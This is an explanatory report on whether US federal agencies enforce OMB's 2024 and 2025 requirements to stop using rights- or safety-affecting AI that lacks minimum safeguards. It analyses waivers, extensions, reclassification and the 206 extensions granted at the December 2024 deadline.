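# Do Government Mandates to Halt Noncompliant AI Systems Get Enforced? The US Federal Record

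## What a shutdown requirement is, and who could enforce it

In US federal AI policy, a shutdown requirement is a rule that a government agency must stop using an AI system that lacks certain safeguards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management rules for federal agencies, first imposed one in March 2024 and gave agencies until 1 December that year to comply. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with a version whose deadline was 3 April 2026. Both versions cover AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety, such as who gets a public benefit or how a hospital treats a patient. The safeguards, which OMB calls minimum practices, include testing, a written assessment of the system's likely effects, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal decisions.

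Evidence of whether agencies complied comes mostly from lists of AI systems that the agencies compile themselves. An agency may remove a system from its list, or change the system's description, for many reasons besides enforcement of the rule.

### Use cases and inventories

These lists, called inventories, count use cases. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case, roughly, as a specific situation in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to do its work, improve its decisions or benefit the public. The Department of Veterans Affairs has one for summarizing clinical data and another for a voice assistant in its call centers. Government Executive (2026) lists both among the department's high-impact uses, which need the safeguards. Another use case, analyzing camera and radar data to spot activity at the border, comes from an earlier round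 of inventories that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

A use case is narrower than a product. One language model can summarize a patient's record in one office and draft a press release in another, and the first use may need safeguards that the second does not.

The duty to list use cases dates from December 2020, when Donald Trump's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) required most civilian agencies to prepare a yearly inventory of their current and planned AI uses, excluding classified and sensitive ones, and to publish it as far as practicable. The order also contained an early form of the shutdown rule. Within 120 days of finishing an inventory, an agency had to plan either to bring each AI application into line with the order or to retire it. It then had to "strive" to carry out the plan within another 180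 days, as far as existing resources allowed. The order's standards were broad, such as that AI should be accurate, secure and understandable, so an agency had a lot of room to decide that an application already met them.

Two years later Congress, in the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), put the inventory into statute. OMB's director had to require one from each agency for five years, with exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Congress left out the other half of Trump's scheme: nothing in the Act obliges an agency to stop using anything. That difference still matters. The duty to list has the force of a statute behind it, whereas the duty to stop rests on memoranda that one OMB director can issue and the next can rescind. (A separate law of 2020 does require OMB to issue AI guidance of some kind.)

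The federal technology news site FedScoop describes the first inventories as full of inconsistencies and delays, with some outright errors. They became a compliance record only with the first of the two OMB memoranda, Shalanda Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). Young, then OMB's director, required agencies to mark each use case that was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" and to report how they were managing its risks. Her successor, Russell Vought, rescinded that memorandum and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), which merged the two risk labels into one, "high-impact". The inventory continued under the new administration, and by 2025 it had more than 3,600 entries.

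### Who has power over a noncompliant system

OMB writes the rule, sets the questions that agencies answer in their inventories, and receives notice of every waiver (a written decision to excuse a system from a safeguard) within 30 days. It can also ask for proof of the safeguards in periodic "accountability reviews". Under M-24-10, only OMB could grant an agency more time. But M-25-21 includes no penalty, such as an automatic loss of funds, and no procedure for OMB to turn off a system itself. OMB has other leverage over agencies, notably its role in drafting the president's budget, but M-25-21 does not tie that leverage to the AI rules.

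The official closest to a shutdown decision is the agency's own Chief AI Officer, who has to both promote AI and police its use. In M-24-10, Young made these officers responsible, along with procurement, legal and other officials, for setting up controls to keep their agency from using noncompliant AI. One such control was the Authorization to Operate, the formal approval that a federal information system needs before it runs. In M-25-21, Vought kept the officers' general duty to oversee compliance but dropped the specific duty to set up these controls. A footnote in that memo treats accepting AI risk as a separate process from authorizing a system, so a system could hold a valid authorization and still lack a safeguard that the AI rules require.

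Chief AI Officers may also grant waivers, and they may decide at any time that a use case is high-impact. Responsibility for accepting the risk of an individual use case can sit much lower in the agency. M-25-21 pushes it to the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to give it to officials who answer for the program's results. There is a sensible argument for this, since those officials know the work best, but they also have the most to lose if the system is shut off.

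GAO audits agencies on behalf of Congress, and each large agency also has an inspector general, an independent internal auditor. Both can examine internal documents that the public never sees, but neither can order a system stopped. GAO's 2023 audit produced 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy disagreed with the one addressed to it, and GAO could only keep the item on its website, marked "open". Similarly, the Small Business Administration's inspector general could only recommend that the agency classify its high-impact uses better. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that recommendation alongside earlier criticism of the agency from GAO and Congress.

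Congress has the strongest tools. It could write a shutdown duty into law, make funding conditional on compliance, or summon officials to explain a particular system. The 2022 Act writes the inventory requirement into law, but not a shutdown requirement.

Trump's 2020 order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and both OMB memoranda state in a footnote that they create no rights or obligations for the public. Someone harmed by a noncompliant system would therefore find it very hard to sue over the missing safeguard itself. That person might still have a case under another law, such as one on discrimination or privacy, and a judge could halt the system on that ground. The same footnotes add that if a court suspends part of a memorandum, OMB wants the rest to stay in force.

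### What counts as a shutdown

A shutdown is for noncompliance if the AI was in use, it lacked a safeguard that applied to it, and the agency stopped it for that reason.

The first part rules out projects that an agency cancels during development, even if they were poorly documented. Pilots are a borderline case. They may affect real people, but M-25-21 exempts them from the minimum practices on certain conditions, so a pilot that meets those conditions isn't missing a required safeguard. The second part rules out systems with a valid waiver or extension, because they likewise aren't missing a safeguard that is currently required.

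The third part, cause, is the hardest to establish. Suppose a manager has an old fraud-detection tool that nobody ever tested properly. Testing it now would cost more than the tool is worth, so the manager lets the contract lapse. The rule has arguably worked, since the tool would have stayed on without it, but the file may show only an expired contract. Any count of documented shutdowns will miss cases like this one. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit enforcement when a tool that was going to be replaced anyway is removed a week before the deadline.

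A shutdown under these rules is more limited than the word suggests. It can be temporary, because Young told agencies to stop using noncompliant AI "until they achieve compliance". It also applies to the AI function, so the larger system can keep running. If Veterans Affairs had to switch off its voice assistant, its staff could still answer the phones, and a caller might notice only a longer wait.

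### Seven other outcomes, and how to tell them apart

Most of the alternatives leave the AI running. The simplest is compliance, where the agency adds the missing safeguard and keeps using the system. Compliance can also hide a temporary shutdown. An agency might turn a tool off in April, finish the testing and turn it back on in July, and the next annual inventory would show a deployed system with every answer filled in. A "yes" in the inventory also doesn't establish that the testing was any good, because agencies report on themselves.

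An extension or a waiver permits an agency to keep using a system while a safeguard is missing. Extensions existed only under M-24-10, and OMB granted them for up to a year. The Chief AI Officer grants waivers, which have no fixed end, though M-25-21 requires the officer to certify every year that each one is still valid. Continued use with gaps means the agency keeps using the system without either permission. In an inventory, all three may appear as a deployed system with a blank field, such as the one for impact assessment. A blank can also mean that the assessment exists but nobody finished the form. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to check the separate waiver summaries, which OMB told agencies to post by 3 April 2026.

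Reclassifying an AI use case changes its risk label but may not change the software. OMB's 2025 form asks about safeguards only for use cases that are both fully deployed and high-impact, so once a use case loses the high-impact label, its entry no longer shows whether safeguards are missing. The new label may be correct, if the first one was overcautious or if staff now make a decision that the AI used to drive. M-25-21 presumes that AI for pre-employment screening in federal hiring is high-impact when it is a principal basis for the decision. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI uses supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that followed this advice could run such a tool without the minimum practices.

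Vought required agencies to release a summary of each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, so at least part of the reasoning should be public. But OMB's 2025 reporting instructions include a procedure only for waivers, while OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) covered both waivers and decisions of this kind.

Moving a system back to pilot status removes the same questions by changing its stage of development. A real return to a pilot means fewer users, an end date, and a certificate from the Chief AI Officer. M-25-21 requires the agency to track the certificate centrally but not to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency has scaled the system back or only changed its entry in the "stage" column.

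The last outcome, retirement for another reason, is the easiest to confuse with a shutdown because the AI is off in both cases. Agencies retire software when a contract ends, when something better arrives or when nobody uses it. The "retired" label in the 2025 inventory covers all of these as well as projects that never went live, since OMB applies it to any previously listed use case whose "development and/or use" has ended. The form has no field for the reason. In 2024, OMB at least asked for the date of retirement, and it told agencies to keep retired entries on the list and mark them as no longer in use. Under the 2025 instructions, agencies must include a retired entry in one more inventory and can then drop it.

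An entry may also disappear from the public list while the agency is still using the AI. The agency may have decided to withhold it from the public or concluded that it no longer meets the criteria for inclusion. Agencies can also move some everyday commercial uses into a collective list if they are not high-impact. Because agencies may remove identification numbers from the public file, a renamed use case looks like one that was retired and another that was added. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists during the year. If an agency overwrites the old file, only someone who saved a copy can see what changed.

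Separating the outcomes takes documents that go beyond the inventory:

| Outcome | Is the AI still running? | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown for noncompliance | No, at least until the agency fixes the gap | A dated decision naming the system and the missing safeguard, plus a sign that use ended, such as logs or a revoked authorization |
| Compliance | Yes | The impact assessment and test results themselves, with dates |
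| Extension | Yes, for up to a year | OMB's approval and the agency's plan for catching up |
| Waiver | Yes | The Chief AI Officer's written decision, naming the practice waived |
| Reclassification | Yes | The old and new labels for the same use case, and the written reason for the change |
| Return to pilot status | Yes, on a smaller scale | The Chief AI Officer's certificate, and user numbers before and after |
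| Retirement for another reason | No | A record of the actual reason, such as a replacement or an expired contract |
| Continued use with gaps | Yes | Proof of use after the deadline without the safeguard, and no waiver or extension on file |

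## What the 2024 and 2025 White House memoranda order, and the exceptions they allow

In her 2024 memorandum, Young told agencies to have the minimum practices in place by the deadline "or else stop using" the AI. Vought wrote a year later that if a high-impact use case does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". His memorandum still appears to be in force. The White House list of OMB memoranda, last updated with an entry dated 24 June 2026, includes no successor, and FedScoop still described his memorandum as the governing policy in August 2026.

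| Clause | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Uses presumed to be covered | 28 entries in two lists | 15 entries in one list |
| Minimum practices | Nine for all covered AI, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Extension | Up to one year, from OMB, not renewable | None |
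| Waiver | Chief AI Officer, on either of two grounds | Same officer, same grounds |
| Finding that a presumed use is not covered | Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment | "An appropriate agency official", in writing to the Chief AI Officer |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on four conditions |
| Outside the minimum practices | National security systems and intelligence agencies | The same |
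| Publication | Inventory, waivers, findings, and totals for uses left off the inventory | Inventory, waivers and findings |

### When an agency has to stop

The two memos tie the stop to a date in different ways. Young closed hers with a list of required actions, and one line tells agencies to stop using noncompliant AI by 1 December 2024. Vought's closing list has no such line. He set a 365-day deadline for documenting the practices, and the sentence about discontinuing use follows with no date of its own. On a very literal reading, an agency could be late with its documents without yet having to switch anything off. OMB took a stricter view in its 2025 reporting instructions, which treat 3 April 2026 as the deadline to implement the practices. (Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* gives the date as 15 April, but 365 days from the memo's issue is 3 April.)

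Neither memo defines "safely". In a footnote, Young left agencies to work out how to decommission existing AI without seriously disrupting essential government functions. Vought gave no such guidance, so an agency that took three months to wind a system down could say it was complying, and outsiders would have no standard for judging that claim.

Young also told agencies not to use AI if testing failed to show that it would achieve its benefits, or if those benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. These rules could bar a system with poor results even if its paperwork was complete. Vought kept a short version in his introduction, which says an agency needs a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs badly and must stop using it if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". He did not say who decides whether performance is bad enough.

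Replacing the first memo also gave agencies more time. In January 2025, agencies were supposed to have turned off any covered system that lacked required safeguards and had no extension or waiver. After 3 April 2025, they could apparently turn such a system back on and take a year to add the missing safeguards. Even the longest extension under the first memo would have expired about four months before the new deadline.

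### The safeguards themselves

Vought requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Testing before deployment that reflects expected real-world outcomes, with a plan for reducing risks.
2. An AI impact assessment, covering the system's purpose, benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It must include the comments of an independent reviewer inside the agency and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.
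3. Ongoing monitoring for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Training and assessment for the people who operate the AI.
5. Human oversight, with a fail-safe when practicable.
6. Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

Young's list was about twice as long for AI that affected people's rights. She required agencies to tell a person when AI had led to a decision against them, offer a human alternative where practicable, and check whether the AI performed worse for some demographic groups than for others. Vought dropped all three as separate duties, although the impact assessment he requires must still describe any planned steps against unlawful discrimination. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the change as a move from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards.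 Young also called for a human to review each system at least once a year, whereas Vought calls only for "periodic" review, where feasible.

The duty to stop applies less often under the shorter list of requirements. An unchanged benefits tool that lacked only an opt-out broke the rules in December 2024 but met them in April 2025. The qualifiers in the new list have a similar effect. An agency that offers no appeal can argue that it still complies because an appeal is not "appropriate" for that system. The impact assessment leaves less room for argument because the agency must produce a signed document.

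### Bodies and systems outside the rules

Neither memo covers AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence and military command systems. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices for their other AI, though both memos encourage them to follow the practices. The Defense Department must follow the practices outside its national security systems, but it does not have to list its AI uses individually. Young's memo partly made up for this by requiring yearly totals for unlisted uses, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they complied, but Vought's memo dropped that requirement. If the Defense Department shut down a noncompliant AI system, or failed to, there would now be little public record of it beyond the summary of each waiver that OMB still expects the department to publish.

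The exemption also applies within civilian departments. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* notes that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory omits uses by its Office of Intelligence and Analysis because that office belongs to the intelligence community. When OMB published a draft of the first memo, some commenters feared that agencies would use a trivial national security purpose to shield a policing or immigration tool. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that President Biden's executive order had excluded national security systems, and that federal law limits which systems qualify. Those systems have their own directives. Trump issued one in June 2026 that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies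 to move faster on AI* (2026).

State and local governments are outside the rules too, even when they run programs with federal money.

### What changed in the "principal basis" test

The minimum practices apply only when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. Both memos include this test in their definitions, and Just Security noted it in the 2024 text. Vought's 2025 memo also added the test to the list of presumed uses, where it replaced a broader one.

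Vought's definition stayed close to Young's. It is a little wider in one respect, since Young's definition of rights-impacting AI covered only decisions about a specific person or entity. It is narrower in another, because Vought removed harm to the climate and the environment.

The larger change is to when AI is presumed to be covered. Young's 2024 memo presumed coverage if an agency used the AI for a listed purpose and it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Vought's 2025 memo presumes it only if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for the decision. Suppose a program flags benefit claims for possible fraud, and staff weigh the flag alongside other evidence. The flag significantly influences the result, so under the 2024 memo the agency had to treat the program as covered until its Chief AI Officer found otherwise. Under the 2025 memo, the agency can first decide whether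 the flag is a principal basis, and if it decides the flag is not, the presumption doesn't apply. The 2025 memo therefore presumes only that the decision has a significant effect on someone, which is rarely in doubt for a benefit or an arrest.

It is less clear whether the agency must write that conclusion down. Vought requires documentation whenever an official finds that a use "in these categories" is not high-impact. If a category is a subject, such as fraud detection, then every fraud tool found not to be high-impact needs a written finding and a public summary. If a category includes only tools that serve as a principal basis for a decision, the fraud program needs neither. One of his footnotes describes AI that operates within "high-impact categories" without being a principal basis for a decision, which favors the first reading.

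Vought also shortened the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Brookings notes that he dropped election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. He removed emotion detection and child custody recommendations as well. These uses can still be high-impact under the general definition, but the agency no longer presumes that they are.

Neither memo explains how important an output must be to count as a principal basis. Just Security reads "a principal basis" as an important factor, though not necessarily the main one. That fits the grammar, since a decision can have several principal bases. The article also criticizes the phrase as vague and hard to measure, leaving officials wide discretion.

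The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) uses a narrower reading in its August 2026 hiring advice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. According to FedScoop, OPM reasons that an AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, because the official's review supplies the justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that this allows a tool to avoid the safeguards even when it has a large effect on an outcome. For example, a hiring tool may summarize candidates and recommend some of them before a manager chooses. Many agencies had already used similar reasoning in their 2025 inventories.

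Under Vought's 2025 memo, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so OPM acknowledges that it can't rely on a manager merely being present. Its argument depends on how much the manager does. A manager who reads only the AI's summary of an application has not reviewed the supporting data. Reading the application itself would probably count as reviewing the data, but it would take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. People also tend to defer to automated recommendations. Young's 2024 memo named this tendency and required training against it, but the 2025 memo doesn't mention it.

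### The ways out

A finding that a presumed use is not high-impact exempts it from all seven practices. Young allowed only the Chief AI Officer to make this finding, barred delegation, and required a documented risk assessment of the system in its context. The officer had to report the finding to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it still held. Vought lets "an appropriate agency official" make the finding, with written notice to the Chief AI Officer. He requires neither a risk assessment nor a yearly certification. The finding stands unless the Chief AI Officer reverses it, which the officer can do at any time.

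Under the main text of the 2025 memo, OMB sees these findings only on request, but the list of actions at the end has agencies report them to OMB directly. Vought did not resolve this inconsistency.

The pilot exemption is new. Young encouraged agencies to use pilots for the final stage of testing, but "with strong monitoring, evaluation, and safeguards in place", and she excused testing from the minimum practices only under controlled conditions. Vought exempts a pilot on four conditions:

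- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go forward, and the agency tracks the certificate centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The pilot exemption has no limit on the number of users or the length of the pilot, so what qualifies is largely up to the Chief AI Officer. But the exemption is for a "proposed" use case, so it is a poor fit for a system that has been in general use for years and that an agency would like to call a pilot once the deadline arrives.

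The waiver excuses one system from one or more of the practices. Only the Chief AI Officer can sign it, in coordination with other officials and after a written risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The officer must find that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The waiver does not require OMB's approval, but the officer must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid.

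Two accounts of the waiver overstate how much changed in 2025. The "unacceptable impediment" ground has the same wording in both memos, though Langevin calls the 2025 version broader and more permissive. Young had already told agencies to publish a summary and justification for each waiver, which Brookings describes as a new requirement. She added that duty and the yearly certification after commenters complained that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion. Some commenters wanted time limits on waivers, or no waivers at all, but OMB adopted neither. Agencies can set stricter rules. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

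Extensions are the only exception in the 2024 memo that Vought's 2025 memo removed. Under the 2024 memo, an agency that could not feasibly comply in time had to apply to OMB for an extension before 15 October 2024. It had to explain why it could not comply, describe what it was doing about the risks in the meantime, and submit a plan for meeting every requirement. OMB granted a number of these extensions.

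Without extensions, an agency that is late with an impact assessment has no clear grounds for a waiver. Both grounds concern the effects of fulfilling the requirement, and writing an assessment seldom endangers anyone or halts operations. Losing the tool until the assessment is done would disrupt operations, and a Chief AI Officer could argue that this disruption also justifies a waiver. OMB might accept that argument, but the text doesn't say so.

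### One face-matching tool, step by step

Suppose a federal police agency uses software to compare a still from a train station camera with several million booking photographs. The software returns the ten closest matches, and an analyst sends the most likely name to a detective. The agency has used the software nationwide for three years. On 3 April 2026, the agency has every safeguard in place except an impact assessment.

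The rules apply because the agency does not belong to the intelligence community and the software is not part of a national security system. Vought's list of presumed uses includes identifying criminal suspects and using facial biometrics in law enforcement. The software probably also fits a separate entry on picking one person out of many in publicly accessible spaces.

It is harder to say whether the list of ten faces is a principal basis for a decision, because the answer depends on which decision the agency looks at. If detectives need other evidence before they arrest anyone, the agency can say that the arrest rests on that evidence. But the decision to investigate this person rests almost entirely on the match. The analyst's review does little to change that, because the analyst can reject any of the ten faces but can't find one that the software missed.

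If an official nevertheless decides that the tool is not high-impact, the official notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing and the agency publishes a summary. The tool can then keep running without the assessment.

If the official decides that the tool is high-impact, the agency should have finished the assessment by now. The agency can't get an extension, and it can't plausibly call a tool used nationwide for three years a pilot for a "proposed" use. The Chief AI Officer could sign a waiver, but would have to explain how writing an assessment increases risk or impedes critical operations. Without a waiver, the agency must turn off the matching function until it completes the assessment. It can keep the photographs, and detectives can still look people up by name, because the order applies only to the part of a system that relies on AI.

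An agency can often argue either way about whether a tool's output is a principal basis for a decision, and concluding that it isn't leaves the agency with far less work. The official who classifies the tool can therefore matter more than the Chief AI Officer who would have to sign the waiver.

### OMB's power to order a stop, and the missing penalty

One commenter on the 2024 draft doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop using AI. OMB gave three grounds for its authority. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs it to issue a memorandum to agencies on their use of AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 lets its director address any other concern relevant to ensuring "appropriate use" and protecting privacy and government data. And OMB has long had authority to set binding policy on how agencies manage information technology.

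OMB's description of these three grounds does not mention shutting anything down. The 2022 provision is also a slightly odd source for such a power, since the same subsection deals with federal contracts for AI. The older authority over information technology looks like the firmest of the three, because deciding which software an agency may run is a fairly ordinary use of it. OMB's argument did not depend on the Biden executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025, and Vought cites the same two AI statutes for his own memo.

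OMB may order an agency to stop using a system, but neither memo sets a penalty for agencies that ignore such an order or otherwise breach its requirements. Commenters noticed this in the draft and asked OMB to make budget approvals and funding recommendations depend on compliance. OMB replied that it had "multiple methods for conducting oversight" and that it was neither necessary nor appropriate to commit to those consequences in advance, particularly when the relevant statutes and executive orders did not specify them. This position has some merit, because if OMB cut a benefits program's budget over fraud software that lacked an assessment, the people waiting for benefits would suffer most. But OMB did not say what it would do instead when an agency failed to comply.

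OMB also rejected a proposal to have agencies name the officer responsible for each step in their public compliance plans. It argued that a fixed list of names would soon be out of date and would add little accountability. The 2025 memo requires someone to sign the impact assessment, so an agency's own files should contain a name. The memo sets no consequence for signing a poor assessment or for running a system without a signed one.

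Neither memo gives people outside government any rights to enforce, so they cannot directly pressure agencies to comply. Agencies' record under earlier federal AI policies is not encouraging. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions those policies required, though some of the rest may have happened without leaving public evidence.

### An officer who promotes AI and polices it

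The main argument for leaving these decisions to agencies is that an AI system's risks depend on the context in which it is used. OMB made this argument in 2024, when it declined to run the safeguards through a single government-wide approval process. It noted that the risks of a program that summarizes text differ greatly depending on whether the text is a news article or a veteran's application for benefits. A central office would have to learn thousands of such settings and would probably be slow.

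Moving slowly also has drawbacks. In the White House's (2025) announcement of the new policy, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing for agencies' widening gap in AI adoption. *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's blog post about its hiring memo, complains that federal hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. If OPM is right, some agencies were avoiding useful software that the rules never restricted.

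One objection is that the official who has this discretion is also responsible for promoting AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls Chief AI Officers "change agents and AI advocates", although it also makes them responsible for mitigating the risks of higher-impact AI. Young had already asked the officers to advocate for the benefits of AI, both inside their agencies and to the public, while overseeing compliance. An officer judged by how much AI the agency adopts has little reason to shut off a popular tool over a missing document, and the same officer can grant a waiver.

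A Chief AI Officer can still act as a check. Just Security reports that Eric Hysen, who held the post at DHS under Biden, reviewed an algorithm that scores how likely immigrants are to abscond. His team found that the department had not tested it enough for bias and ran more tests, which showed no demographic bias. The immigration enforcement agency agreed to keep testing. An officer who only promoted AI would have had no reason to review the algorithm, but this is one case, and the system stayed in use.

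Much also depends on the officer's other duties. Langevin notes that some Chief AI Officers have dedicated staff and technical expertise, while others serve in an acting capacity or also hold an unrelated job. Some agencies involve other officials in the decision. At the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared technology, waiver requests go to a board of senior officials as well as the Chief AI Officer.

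Langevin accepts that agencies need to judge risks in their own setting, but she argues that they should all follow the same procedure. People who know hospitals should decide how to test a hospital tool, but the agency has an interest of its own in whether the tool falls under the rules at all. Vought loosened the procedure most for that second decision. He left the waiver nearly as strict as before, with a senior signature, a risk assessment and a report to OMB. An official can avoid all three by deciding that the system was never high-impact, a decision the Chief AI Officer does not have to sign.

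## The first deadline, December 2024: extensions for most systems

Most systems under the rule stayed in use after the first deadline, 1 December 2024, because OMB had given agencies more time. That month, OMB reported 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting use cases and 206 extensions in *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a summary on the website of the federal Chief Information Officers Council. No OMB or agency publication about the deadline documents an agency stopping a system because it lacked a safeguard.

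### Plans that left out the shutdown

Agencies had to publish a compliance plan by 23 September 2024, ten weeks before the deadline. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, looked for the plans of 50 agencies and found 31. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) credits many agencies with adopting a common federal framework for managing AI risk, but finds most of the plans too general to be of much use. Some only restated OMB's requirements. The Energy Department wrote that a working group would confirm the safeguards were in place, but it didn't give the criteria or explain what it would do about a system that fell short.

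EPIC had pressed OMB to require more disclosure, so its standard was demanding. An agency can also publish a vague plan but do detailed work internally. Veterans Affairs (VA), one of the agencies Tobin-Miyaji criticized, had an internal document that went through typical uses and gave a written reason for each risk label, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). Still, readers could expect a plan for meeting a shutdown deadline to explain who would shut a system down and how.

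### Why the share is not simply 91 percent

Dividing 206 by 227 gives 91 percent. The trouble is that the two numbers don't describe the same set of systems.

The figure of 227 comes from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), which combined the lists of 37 agencies as of 17 December. The version updated on 23 January, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), added four more agencies. Three of them (Education, Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration) reported no rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses. The fourth, the Justice Department, reported 124, which accounts for the whole rise from 227 to 351.

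| | 17 December 2024 | 23 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | 37 | 41 |
| All AI use cases | 1,757 | 2,133 |
| Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | 227 | 351 |
| Of these, Veterans Affairs | 145 | 145 |
| Of these, Justice | Not yet listed | 124 |
| 206 extensions as a share | 91% | 59% |

OMB did not say whether the 206 extensions included any for Justice. They could have, because agencies had to request extensions by mid-October, two months before the inventories were due. Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, reports only five extensions for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had 34 of the 227 entries on the December list. Even if all 193 entries from other agencies had extensions, the total would be only 198. This suggests that at least eight extensions went to systems outside the list, and Justice is the obvious candidate.

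So the share for the December list was at most 87 percent, and it may have been much lower. For the January list, 59 percent is a reasonable estimate. It is too low if OMB approved more extensions for Justice after mid-December, and too high if some of the 206 extensions went to uses that agencies kept off the public lists.

The inventory also includes systems still in development and systems already retired, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). Hysen counted 39 covered uses at DHS, five more than OMB's list shows, and ten of the 39 were not yet deployed. At VA, 130 uses, covered or not, were in the "operation and maintenance" stage, so at least 15 of its 145 covered uses were at some other stage. If extensions went mainly to systems in daily use, the share of those systems with an extension was higher than 59 percent.

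VA held 64 percent of the December total, mostly in its hospitals and clinics. A spokesperson told Nextgov that a large proportion of the department's AI uses were medical devices already cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. Those clearances suggest that many of the systems on the list were less risky than the phrase "noncompliant AI" implies, though they don't establish that the devices met OMB's rules, which also required agencies to test AI in real-world conditions and monitor it afterwards. The size of VA's share may also reflect how readily it labeled systems as affecting rights or safety. The Department of Health and Human Services reported more AI uses than any other agency, 271, and gave four of them that label.

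### What was missing, and what OMB weighed

Agencies most often needed more time for independent evaluation, the mitigation of emerging risks, and the AI impact assessment. A month later, however, Clare Martorana, then the federal Chief Information Officer, gave a much more positive account. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025) wrote that as of 16 December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent, and that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases".

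These figures are compatible with 206 extensions, because a system needed one if it lacked a single required practice. For example, a hospital might have assessed and independently evaluated a program that reads scans, but have no process for monitoring it. The program would count as a success in both of Martorana's percentages and still need an extension.

The two documents she cites can't explain all the extensions. Her percentages imply that at most 45 of the 227 uses lacked an impact assessment and at most 68 lacked an independent evaluation. Even if no use lacked both, those gaps would account for only 113 extensions, leaving more than 90 with some other cause. Some of these presumably went to Justice or to others outside the 227. Others must have involved different practices. Only about half of the rights-impacting uses, for example, had a way for people to appeal a result or opt out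 of the AI, although agencies had to offer these only where practicable. Timing probably matters too, because an agency that requested an extension in October and finished its assessment in November would be included in the counts of both extensions and completed assessments. All of this relies on what agencies reported about their own systems.

"Select cases" is harder to defend as a description of 206 extensions.

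Besides the justification and interim precautions in each request, OMB considered which critical government services might be interrupted if it refused and the AI had to go offline. That makes sense for a hospital, where suddenly removing a diagnostic tool could hurt patients. But it also gave agencies their strongest case for an extension when they depended heavily on a system. OMB could more easily refuse an extension for a tool that nobody would miss, but shutting off such a tool would be much weaker evidence that the rule is enforced.

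OMB's summary doesn't give the number of extension requests it denied. The inventory form couldn't supply that number either, because OMB used it to ask agencies only whether they had requested an extension. A denial followed by a shutdown would have been the clearest sign of enforcement at this deadline, but there is no documented example.

### No documented waivers or shutdowns

There is no documented waiver from this deadline either. OMB had told agencies to post a summary of each active waiver by 1 December. Its own December summary mentions that the inventory would reveal waivers, but gives no total. Hysen wrote that he had not needed to issue any for DHS's deployed systems. Other agencies may have granted some, but they had little reason to while extensions were available. The grounds for a waiver were narrow, whereas an agency could get an extension just by persuading OMB that it needed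 more time.

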